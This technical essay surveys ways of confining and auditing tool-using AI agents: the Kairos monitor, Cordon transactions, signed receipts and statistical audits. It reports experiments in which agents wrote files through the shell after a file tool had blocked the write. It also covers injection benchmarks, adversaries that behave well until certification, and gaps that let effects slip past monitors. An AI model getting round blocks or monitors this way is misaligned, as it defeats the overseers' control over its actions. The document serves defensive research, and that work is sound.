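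A reference monitor is a component that checks every access a program makes to outside resources. In 1972 James Anderson set three requirements for one: the program can't bypass it, the program can't tamper with it, and it is simple enough for people to verify. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply these requirements to agents and argue that rules written in a prompt meet none of them, because the model receives the rules and an attacker's text in the same input and may follow either. They rate sandboxes on the host computer as meeting all three.

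### Removing tools by name

A simpler precaution is to remove every tool declared to have an unwanted effect. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, worked out what this would achieve for one commercial coding agent. The agent listed the 143 tools available to it in one session and sorted their effects into ten classes, such as writing a file or contacting a person. For each class, Takashita removed every tool declared to have that effect, except the shell, and checked whether the remaining tools could still produce it.

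With only the shell left, the agent could still cause five of the ten classes of effect. It could write files, start processes, reach the network, change the code repository and read secrets from its environment. The other five were changing an external service, publishing something, contacting a person, starting another agent and scheduling a later action. The agent couldn't do these because the shell lacked the credentials they needed, not because the other tools had been removed. Removing only the shell would have eliminated just one class, reading secrets, because the agent had another tool for each of the others.

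This result comes from a single session, in which the agent classified the tools from their descriptions. Takashita calls it "a reading, not an audit". It also leaves out the permission prompts that control individual calls. Misdeclared tools would make the result worse. For example, `lookup_customer` would count as read-only, so it would remain even if every tool declared to change an external service were removed, and it holds its own credentials for the marketing service.

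Li and colleagues found a similar gap in experiments on three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. With approval prompts switched off, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but a shell command could write the same file. A real model given the task wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Network checks had the same weakness. The built-in fetch tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the destination host, but a shell command reached an internal host under all three agents.

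### How Kairos holds an effect

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, put the check at a point that every route has to cross. Their monitor works with agents whose internals the operator can't inspect or change:

1. The agent runs inside a small virtual machine, together with its tools, its memory and every process it starts.
2. Effects can leave the machine only through three channels. The file channel leads to the user's working folder, the network channel to outside services, and the control channel to the user, who sends the task and receives the answer. A tool call and a script that the agent has just written produce the same kinds of file operations and network requests.
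3. The monitor applies the operator's policy to each effect. It refuses the effect if a rule forbids it. It releases the effect if the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a command, come from a trusted source and the destination may receive the data. It defers everything else.
4. Deferred effects wait. The monitor puts file changes in a copy that only the agent can use. It holds requests that would change something outside, such as an HTTP POST, and returns a stand-in reply so that work can continue. If the agent needs the real reply, as when it fetches a web page, the monitor gets a decision before sending the request.
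5. A separate decision-maker, called the oracle, compares the deferred effects with the user's task and with what has happened since. It can be a person, but in the tests it was a language model. It can't overturn a refusal by the policy, and an unreadable answer counts as a refusal.
6. The monitor carries out the released effects, discards the refused ones and tells the agent which effects never happened.

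Waiting can produce evidence that wasn't available at first. In the paper's example, an agent sets up a code repository by following an online guide, whose steps include installing a script that runs before each commit. Many legitimate guides include the same step, so the policy defers the change. When the agent later makes a commit, the script tries to send the user's private key to an outsider. The policy blocks that request, and the oracle then discards the script.

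Formally, let *σ*ᵢ₋₁ be the record of everything that crossed the channels before effect *e*ᵢ. The monitor computes

*δ*(*σ*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ) ∈ {release, refuse, defer}.

The decision can therefore depend on the whole history, and an effect becomes visible outside only after a release. This gives three confinement guarantees:

- Every effect that leaves the isolated environment passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
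- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes visible outside.

The guarantees hold even if the agent and all its tools are hostile, provided that the mediated channels are the only ways out, the host and the monitor work correctly, and the model provider does not cooperate with an attacker. Hempel and colleagues also exclude escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels (hidden signals such as the timing of requests), and harm done by the agent's answer itself.

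None of this ensures that the policy and the oracle make good decisions. A monitor that released everything would satisfy all three guarantees.

### What the Kairos tests measured

Hempel and colleagues measured the quality of the decisions on three benchmarks of planted instructions. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent works out the steps as it goes. In AutoDojo, an attacker rewrites each planted instruction over six rounds to get past the defence.

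| Benchmark and agent model | Attacks that succeed: no defence | Attacks that succeed: Kairos | Harmless tasks completed: no defence | Harmless tasks completed: Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

Each defence's score is the share of harmless tasks it completed multiplied by the share of attacks that failed. On AgentDojo, Kairos scored 82.8%. Progent, which restricts tool calls with a policy that a language model derives from the task, scored 69.2%. CaMeL, which turns the task into a program before reading untrusted data, let through only 0.2% of attacks but scored 37.9% because it completed few of the harmless tasks.

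Deferral accounts for much of the advantage. When the monitor refused everything it would otherwise have deferred, attack success hardly changed, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 85.1% to 42.7%. The oracle also introduces a weakness. The attacks that still succeeded on AutoDojo targeted tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

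Holding effects lowers task completion when later steps depend on them. On AgentDyn under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without it. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, but those that continued past two or more kept only 62%. The oracle's calls added 17.7% to token use in harmless AgentDojo runs and 33.6% under attack. The isolation itself added only about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request.

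Those delays come from the real virtual machine, but the security results come from benchmarks that simulate their tools in memory, where there was no boundary for an effect to cross. Hempel and colleagues used an adapter that turned each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor. The policy had to declare, for every tool, whether it was reversible and which argument named its destination, so the tests relied on a small effect catalogue even though the system can do without one. The results are good evidence about the policy and the oracle when those declarations are right. The claim that Kairos would stop a misdeclared write rests on its design, which I find convincing for effects that cross the boundary.

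### How Cordon checks a whole task

Steps that look reasonable one at a time can be harmful in combination. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating a service failure. The agent reads logs that happen to contain a secret access key, summarizes them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on duty, which may reveal the key.

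Cordon treats such a task as one transaction, a group of changes that a system either accepts or abandons:

1. **Prepare.** File changes go into a private copy of the workspace, called shadow state. Later steps use this copy, so the agent can build on its own work. Messages and other outgoing actions go into an outbox, which doesn't send them yet. Cordon also records which results each change or message depends on.
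2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the whole task against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the operator's policy. It can trace the Slack message back through the summary to the log containing the key, even if the key no longer appears word for word.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the check passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real workspace and sends the approved messages. Otherwise it discards the changes and cancels the messages.

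For a transaction *T* under constraints *C*, the rule is

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*),

where *E* is the set of outgoing effects, and *W* and *D* are the local writes and deletions. In words, a commit requires that the task pass the check, that no outgoing effect has left yet, and that Cordon can still undo every local change.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 risky workflows, made by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. An unprotected agent committed a violation in all 45. Imitations of the existing defences stopped 14 violations, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The comparison favours Cordon somewhat, because the researchers designed the workflows around the failures that transactions address, and each kind of defence was tested on only five of them. Even if the 45 were independent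 random samples from real use, Cordon's true miss rate could still be as high as 6.4%, at 95% confidence.

Cordon's overhead was modest. When the user approved every risky action, a workflow took 31.4 seconds on average, including the wait for approval, compared with 25.6 seconds unprotected. When the user rejected them, it took 23.6 seconds, because Cordon ended unsafe runs early. Undoing a failed step took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume correctly in all 15 trials. On subsets of two ordinary-task benchmarks, the success rate rose from 87.5% to 90.0% on τ-bench and stayed at 100% on Terminal-Bench.

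*Atomix* (2026) describes a similar system and reports that, in a test, the system released all 500 valid irreversible messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. This is a good test of the release rule, but it covers only messages that reached the rule.

Cordon has the same limit, because it intercepts calls at the point where the runtime passes them to tools. Each tool needs a capability specification that lists its reads, writes, effects and approval requirements. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that tools with unobservable side effects may fall outside Cordon's containment. If `lookup_customer` ran as a separate server and its specification listed only a read, Cordon would forward the call, and the outbox would never receive the marketing request.

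Commands that Cordon runs in its own sandbox are an exception. In one test, a helper command that looked routine tried to change the settings for secure remote logins. Cordon detected the actual file change and blocked it. The sandbox also blocks network access unless the tool's declaration includes it, and then allows only listed hosts, so an undeclared request from a command would fail.

Transactions also can't delay external effects indefinitely. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an agent negotiating for a user can't learn the other side's reaction without sending an offer. They also argue that a runtime can't release several irreversible effects on different services as a single unit unless the services cooperate. A crash between two releases can leave an approved plan partly finished, with no way to undo the effects already released.

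### Where `lookup_customer` runs

Whether Kairos would catch the disclosure depends on which side of the boundary the tool's code runs.

| Location of `lookup_customer` | What reaches the monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's isolated environment | The database query and the marketing request | The monitor can stop the disclosure |
| On the same computer, outside the sandbox | Neither request | The disclosure goes out |
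| On a remote server | A request containing a customer number | The disclosure goes out from the remote server |
| On a remote server with its own monitor | The marketing request, at that server's boundary | The server's monitor can stop the disclosure |

Suppose the tool runs inside the virtual machine and the policy names the customer database but not the marketing service. The monitor releases the database query and defers the marketing request. The tool receives a stand-in reply and returns the record, so the employee still gets the right answer. At the end of the task, the oracle has to decide whether looking up a subscription justifies sending customer details to a marketing company. A sensible oracle would refuse. An engineer reading the log would then see that the declaration is wrong and could add a rule against that destination, so later lookups wouldn't need an oracle call for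 it.

An operator could easily end up with the setup in the table's second row by mistake. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandboxed shell tool in Claude Code restricts only shell commands, while MCP servers run directly on the host. Enclosing the whole Claude Code process restricts the servers too. Anthropic also offers the underlying sandbox software separately, which an operator can use to confine an individual MCP server.

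When a tool runs on a remote server, the monitor can't detect the marketing request, and neither can code analysis or test runs, so all three guarantees can hold while the customer's details leak. The monitor also can't tell from the form of the permitted request whether the tool reads or writes, because MCP sends both kinds of call over HTTP as POST requests. It would have to consult the tool's declaration. More generally, Trofimov and Novikov note that a single step for the caller may be a whole workflow for the provider.

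If the company owns the remote server, it can put a monitor there as well, although that monitor may not have a record of which task prompted the lookup. If another company owns it, the operator can block the server, accept the risk or ask the provider for evidence.

### What the company still has to trust

The list of channels has to be complete, and Takashita's own work shows how easy it is to miss one. Takashita built a program that traces which dangerous operations an application's code can reach. It caught all eight holes planted in a trading application, while a search for forbidden names caught two. On a second application, the program first reported three exposed functions that could reach a dangerous operation, when the correct number was 11, because it didn't follow two kinds of connection that the first application didn't use.

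Kairos has fewer exits, but it deliberately leaves one open. The monitor logs and releases traffic to the model's provider because the agent can't work without it. A hostile tool might upload customer records to an attacker's account at the same provider without the provider knowingly cooperating.

The monitor also has to work. Kairos relies on the virtual machine software, the host's operating system, the layer that stages files and the proxy that decrypts network traffic. Simpler sandboxes leave out some of this protection. Anthropic warns that processes in its sandbox share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let one escape. The sandbox's built-in proxy checks the requested hostname but, as Anthropic also notes, doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. A program can therefore sometimes name an allowed host while sending its request to another.

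Finally, the monitor receives a destination and some data, and the policy has to determine whether the data is sensitive and which part of the request is the recipient. Hempel and colleagues call this gap between the raw request and its meaning a semantic gap, and they leave to the oracle whatever the policy can't express.

Mistakes in this translation can cause either an unnecessary deferral or a leak. If Kairos doesn't recognize a trusted value, it defers the effect, which is safe. But it detects sensitive data by looking for matching text, ignoring capitalization and spaces. If `lookup_customer` hashed each email address before sending it, nothing would match. An unnamed marketing service would still cause a deferral, but if the operator had already approved that service for newsletters, the policy could release the request as public data.

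### Is this base really smaller?

Defenders of confinement reply that without it, the company would have to trust every tool's declaration. The monitor's channels stay the same whether the agent has 20 tools or 2,000, and they cover scripts written after the catalogue review. One team can examine the boundary once, attack it and keep it under version control.

I think the reply succeeds for Kairos's confinement guarantees, which don't depend on any tool's declaration and cover a forgotten integration inside the boundary like any other. The software involved isn't small, but many other systems use the same components, and a company can test them without knowing what each tool is for.

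The reply is weaker when applied to the decision to release a deferred effect. An operator still has to list trusted sources, sensitive data and approved destinations, and that list grows with the number of services the agent uses. It may be much shorter than a tool catalogue, because many tools can share a destination. Omissions are also less of a problem than in a catalogue, because Kairos defers requests to unlisted destinations. A company could avoid relying on the oracle by refusing every deferred effect, but on AgentDojo that halved the number of harmless tasks completed.

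Cordon supports the reply much less well. Outside its command sandbox, it needs a specification for every tool, so it adds a runtime of about 14,400 lines to the trusted base without removing the catalogue. Trofimov and Novikov find the same dependence in Atomix, which relies on properties that developers declare in its tool adapters. These systems are useful for checking a task's combined effects, but a company worried about misdeclared writes would need to put them behind a boundary like Kairos's.

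## Where the approaches disagree, and what would settle it

An operator can't use code analysis, test runs or confinement to see what a tool does when another company runs it. Checking where a declaration came from works for any tool but doesn't catch an honest mistake. The right choice therefore depends on facts about the tools, some of which the operator can find out.

### Can anyone outside the provider see the write?

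To its caller, a remote tool is a black box, because the caller learns only what the reply contains. Trofimov and Novikov derive limits on what a runtime can guarantee in that position. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The runtime doesn't know whether the payment went through, and each thing it could do next may be wrong:

- Sending the request again may pay the invoice twice.
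- Carrying on as if the payment had succeeded may leave the invoice unpaid.
- Requesting a refund may return money that nobody paid.
- Abandoning the task may leave an unwanted payment in place.

Waiting avoids all four errors, but then the task never finishes. Other limits remain even when every reply arrives. If two agents make irreversible changes to one record and the order matters, the runtime has no general way to repair the result. Withdrawing an offer doesn't undo what a supplier has already done in response to it.

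These limits apply even when every declaration is accurate, because Trofimov and Novikov leave misclassified tools out of their model. A misdeclared write leaves the runtime worse off than a lost payment reply does, because after a lost reply it can at least identify what to check.

A status endpoint is an address where the runtime can look up what became of an earlier request. MCP's experimental tasks provide something similar: the server returns a handle, and the runtime uses it to check on the job until it ends. The handle can also get lost in transit, which leaves the runtime unsure about the request that started the job. For `lookup_customer`, a status endpoint would correctly report that the lookup had finished, but it would report the marketing request only if the provider had included it.

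Signed receipts are harder to alter afterwards, but their value depends on what they record and who signs them. IETF's draft specification *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) describes receipts that record the decision to allow or refuse a call, not the call's effect. *CATP* (2026) describes receipts from the operator's side and acknowledges that they can't independently prove the host's honesty. *PCM* (2026) points out that an agent that signs its own results can mark them however it likes, so the protocol bases its guarantee on who set each field rather than on who signed the message.

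Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, has the service that receives the call sign the receipt. The protocol, Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent presents an authorization token that contains its owner's public encryption key.
2. The service carries out the request and writes a short record with the time, the result status, and cryptographic hashes of the input and output.
3. It encrypts the record so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and submits it to a public log.
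4. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to that token, checks the signatures and decrypts the records.

Someone who controls the agent and its runtime still can't forge a receipt, because the service holds the signing key. The cryptography adds only about 0.45 milliseconds per call.

For `lookup_customer`, the lookup server would sign an accurate receipt containing a hash of the customer number, a hash of the returned record and the word "success". A receipt from the marketing service, which also received a request, would reveal the disclosure. But the integration logs in with its own credentials and there is no reason for it to pass on the agent's token, so the marketing service couldn't determine whose key to use or where to file the receipt. Universal adoption of Sello wouldn't fix this by itself, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

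| Evidence | What it would contain for `lookup_customer` | Whom the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Status endpoint | The lookup finished | The lookup server's operator |
| Receipt from the agent's runtime | The runtime allowed the lookup | Whoever runs the agent |
| Sello receipt from the lookup server | Hashes of the customer number and the returned record | The lookup server, the log's operator and the registry of signing keys |
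| Provider's log of outgoing requests | The marketing request, if the log covers it | The provider, to keep a complete log and show all of it |
| Marketing service's own records | The customer's details arrived | The marketing service |

The last two rows contain the answer, but both require the operator to trust the provider whose conduct is in question. A provider that forgot about the integration has little reason to hide its network log, so the log is a good way to detect a mistake but is less reliable for detecting a lie.

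A missing receipt is weak evidence that nothing happened. A public log can show that it contains a given receipt, but Sello doesn't require the log to prove that it returned every matching one. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that a valid signature likewise doesn't show that the signer included every relevant fact. In *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, Toraman (2026) requires software that checks receipts to distinguish "the producer made no claim" from "the verifier received no acceptable evidence". The software must not report either as proof that nothing happened. Toraman also distinguishes what a system reports from what took place.

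An operator can sometimes get evidence without anyone's cooperation. Suppose the company adds an invented customer to the database, with an email address used nowhere else, and calls the remote `lookup_customer` once. If a newsletter arrives at that address, the details have left the lookup server, even if the provider believes otherwise. If nothing arrives, the marketing service may still have stored the details.

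To settle the question for remote tools in general, a few providers would have to let an auditor record every outgoing request from their servers for a month. The auditor could then count how many of the undeclared writes the receipts, status endpoints and invented customers had also revealed. If the count included most of the writes, operators could reasonably rely on outside evidence. Otherwise, they should treat any call to an unmonitored remote server as a possible external write.

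### Is the wrong declaration a mistake or a deception?

Random testing can find a forgotten integration, but it can't rule out a tool that behaves well only during tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) calculates how much harm an adversary can cause by waiting until testing ends.

In Singh's model, an evaluator observes a system, certifies it if the results are good enough, and then stops checking. An adversary with continuing access does nothing until the certificate is issued, then starts causing harm. Before certification, the evaluator's records have the same distribution as those of a harmless system, so no analysis of them can reveal the adversary. Behera and Payal's argument about two worlds with the same record relies on the same fact.

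Suppose the evaluator certifies a harmless system with probability at least 1 − *γ*, and *H* unobserved calls follow. If the harm rate is *v* when the adversary is active and *p* otherwise, the expected extra harm is at least

*H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − *γ*).

The formula gives 1,900 harmful calls for a 95% chance of certifying a harmless system, 10,000 later calls, and harm rates of 20% and zero. It doesn't include the number of test runs. A stricter test can support a stronger claim about behaviour during the test, but it can't limit what happens afterwards. The original statistical guarantee remains correct because it covered only the test period.

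Singh proposes continued monitoring and revocable approval. With permanent revocation, the total harm above a chosen reference rate grows roughly with the square root of the number of calls, so four times as many calls means about twice the excess harm. In a test against an adversary that knew the monitor's rule and could see its running score, monitoring reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks. One drawback was that the agent carried out fewer tasks after a revocation.

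The monitor needs trustworthy records of harm, which Singh assumes, so its labels can't come from the effect catalogue.

The surveys of MCP servers found far more inaccurate descriptions than suspicious ones, which suggests that mistakes are more common than deception, though successful deception would be hard to detect. An operator who uses only colleagues' tools can reasonably start with random tests, but confinement like that of Kairos makes more sense for strangers' tools because its guarantees hold even if a tool is hostile.

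Comparing test calls with production calls can help show whether a tool behaves differently when tested. Suppose the company uses the same recorder in the test network and in production, and finds no undeclared writes in 300 test calls but five in 300 production calls. If the underlying rate were the same in both, the chance of all five falling in production would be about 3%. This would be fairly strong evidence that the test differs from real use in some way that matters. It wouldn't show intent, because a missing access key in the test network could also prevent the writes. Whatever the cause, the operator can conclude that more runs in the same test network won't help.

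### Does yesterday's check cover today's tool?

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how much an operator can learn from old logs about a planned change, such as a stricter gate. The method replays each logged task until the new rule would act differently from the old one. If the rules never differ, the log already contains the outcome. If the new rule would stop the task, the operator decides beforehand how to count it. If the agent would continue along a different path, the operator has to rerun the task from a saved state or accept a range of possible outcomes.

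In one experiment, a new gate refused risky calls but let the agent try again. A log of 7,200 tasks was only enough to narrow the harm rate to between 24.4% and 34.5%. Rerunning just the blocked tasks gave an estimate of 27.9%, close to the 28.8% measured in live runs.

The method assumes invariance, meaning that apart from the planned change, everything stays as it was when the operator collected the logs. Zhao and colleagues warn that an undeclared change to a tool makes the logged steps unrepresentative. Suppose a developer adds the marketing call to `lookup_customer` after the company has collected its logs. Replay will reuse the old "harmless" label for every lookup. Because it will do this in the tasks it treats as settled, the range for the unsettled tasks won't reflect the error.

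Some changes are obvious. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the agent's model, the new model reproduced none of 99 logged tasks, so the operator would know that they could conclude nothing from the old logs. But `lookup_customer` gives the same answers as before, so the replay would look the same.

How often do tools change without notice? Several studies bear on this, but each observes a different part of a tool.

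*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official MCP registry. Between versions, 51.1% changed what they advertised, and 40.6% made a silent change, such as rewriting a description while keeping the same identifiers. In 4.2% of cases, the server's remote address moved to a different host under the same name. Many of the silent changes were probably harmless rewording. But the registry doesn't store tool definitions, so an operator can't use it to tell when a tool's annotations changed.

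Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days. About 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and the most active 5% of servers made 61% of the changes. Rechecking only the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, because most of the servers that changed had no earlier description change on record. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and periodically sweeping the whole registry for new arrivals and anything missed.

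Tool definitions also change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that 32.5% of the initial tools on the servers it tracked had been modified by the latest version, and 22.1% had been deprecated. None of these three studies measured what the tools did when called.

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. When an operator admits a tool, ProbeID stores the tool's responses to a set of test inputs. Later it sends a secret random selection of those inputs and compares the new responses with the stored ones. Over eleven weeks, the researchers rechecked 59 tools on 16 real servers, and 7 gave responses that differed from the stored ones although their pinned versions hadn't changed. An operator who rechecks only when a version number changes would have missed them. But ProbeID compares only responses, and `lookup_customer` returns the same record with or without the marketing call,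 so the tool would pass every time.

The table shows which checks would detect the marketing call if it were added after approval. Version binding, as in ClosureBound, supplies the build fingerprint.

| How the marketing call is added | Hash of the tool's description | Build fingerprint | Response comparison | Log of outgoing requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer adds it to a new build | No | Yes | No | Yes |
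| An administrator turns it on in the settings | No | Only if the fingerprint includes the settings | No | Yes |
| Another company adds it to its remote server | No | Only with evidence of the running build | No | Only in that company's log |

Rechecking on a build change has the advantage of happening before anyone uses the new tool. A log shows the write only after it has happened, and how much that matters depends on how often someone reads the log. Suppose the agent makes 200 lookups a day and the marketing call starts at a random moment. With a complete recheck every 30 days, the call goes undetected for 15 days on average, and the company discloses details in 3,000 lookups. If a program checks the log once a day, the average is 100 lookups. A monitor that holds unfamiliar requests would prevent the disclosures, as long as the tool runs inside the monitor's boundary.

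Rechecking a tool when it changes and observing it continuously complement each other, but an operator with limited time may have to choose. The choice depends on what share of new external writes arrive with a new build or a recorded change of settings, which has not been measured. Researchers could measure it by logging builds, settings and outgoing requests for the same tools over several months. If nearly all new writes came with such a change, rechecking on change would be enough for most tools. If many came without one, operators would need continuous observation.

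### Can an operator add declaration error to the guarantee?

The statistical bound leaves out harm that the record misses. One response is to add a term for that harm to the guarantee. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) does something like this for a system that certifies what an agent did. In that system, a gateway approves each action, a separate component called the effector carries it out, and a recorder adds a signed event to a history. A validator program then checks the history against five rules.

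Their main theorem bounds the chance that the validator accepts a history that hides a violation. In simplified form,

P(accepted but wrong) ≤ *c* + *ε*_tc + *ε*_dep + *ε*_clock,

where *c* is the chance that someone breaks the cryptography. The other terms are the chances that an effect leaves no event, that a step uses an input it didn't declare, and that the recorder's clock fails.

The dependency term, *ε*_dep, is needed because the validator can compare only declared inputs. Rhodes and Kang construct an example in which a step reads a hidden value. All of its declared inputs match the record, so the history passes, but running the step again gives a different result. They conclude that the validator can't detect undeclared dependencies from the history alone.

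`lookup_customer` could contribute to two of the terms. If the code reads an undeclared setting that turns the marketing integration on, that setting is a hidden dependency and belongs in *ε*_dep. The marketing request is an unrecorded effect and belongs in *ε*_tc. Rhodes and Kang prove that unrecorded effects can't occur if the effector alone holds the credentials for making changes and waits for the recorder's confirmation each time. The lookup server has its own credentials for the marketing service, so that proof doesn't apply.

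Naming the error terms makes the guarantee more transparent but doesn't supply their values. Rhodes and Kang say the values depend on how well an operator runs the system, and their experiments don't estimate them. A company that set *ε*_dep to zero because the validator had never reported a problem would be making a mistake, since the validator can't detect one.

An audit can supply a value. Suppose the company now has 1,000 tools. It picks 100 at random, tests each thoroughly, and finds no misdeclared writes. The 95% upper limit on the share of misdeclared tools is

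1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%.

The 3% limit applies to the share of tools in the catalogue, so adding it to the 1% limit on recorded harm does not give a 4% limit on total harm. If `lookup_customer` is the only misdeclared tool, it makes up 0.1% of the catalogue, well within the 3% limit, and the audit had a 90% chance of leaving it out. But it receives 20% of the calls, and every one of them discloses a customer's details.

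The guarantee is about calls, so the audit should sample calls. The company picks 100 at random from all the agent's calls, including those that skip the gate, and an engineer examines the network log for each one. If `lookup_customer` receives 20% of calls, the chance that none of the 100 is a lookup is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. If all 100 are clean, the same formula limits the share of calls with a misdeclared write to 2.95%, and the company can add that to its limit on recorded harm. With 299 clean calls, the audit's limit falls to 1%.

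Adding the two limits takes care because a conformal limit holds on average over calibration samples, while the audit's limit holds with 95% confidence. A company that wants a single confidence level for the total can use a limit on recorded harm that also holds with 95% confidence. The total then holds with at least 90% confidence. The audited calls must also represent future ones, so the company must repeat the audit when a busy tool changes. A random sample of calls will seldom include a tool that the agent uses once a month to transfer a large amount of money, so such tools need separate tests.

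A larger problem is that an audit bounds only the errors its instruments can detect. Suppose 30% of the agent's calls go to remote servers whose operators share no logs. The engineer can't find an undeclared write behind any of those calls, so the company has to allow for the possibility that all of them make one. Let *α* be the limit on recorded harm, *U* the audit's limit on detectable misdeclared writes, and *ρ* the share of calls whose effects nobody on the company's side can observe. Then

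true harm rate ≤ *α* + *U* + *ρ*.

With 1%, 2.95% and 30%, the total is about 34%. This is a worst case, since most remote tools probably declare their effects correctly and many undeclared writes do little harm. But the company can calculate *ρ* from its own records, and more sampling will not reduce it.

Even where the instruments should work, they may miss some writes. Kraishan's study shows how to measure this. It checked the program that scanned the servers' code for security problems against 414 hand-labeled results. Between 17% and 93% of the program's warnings were correct, depending on the type of problem, and 2 of 120 files it had passed contained a real problem. An operator can test a network recorder more directly by making known writes and counting how many it reports. If it reports only half of them, the limit supported by a clean audit of 100 calls rises from 2.95% to 5.9%.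 This correction covers only the kinds of write the operator tested.

A company can also use these numbers to choose between the approaches. If all its tools run on its own servers, *ρ* can be close to zero, and a few hundred audited calls may be enough to make a statistical guarantee meaningful. If 30% of its calls go to other companies' servers, where it can't see what they do, it would gain more from moving those tools inside a monitored boundary, or from getting the providers' logs, than from any improvement to the gate.
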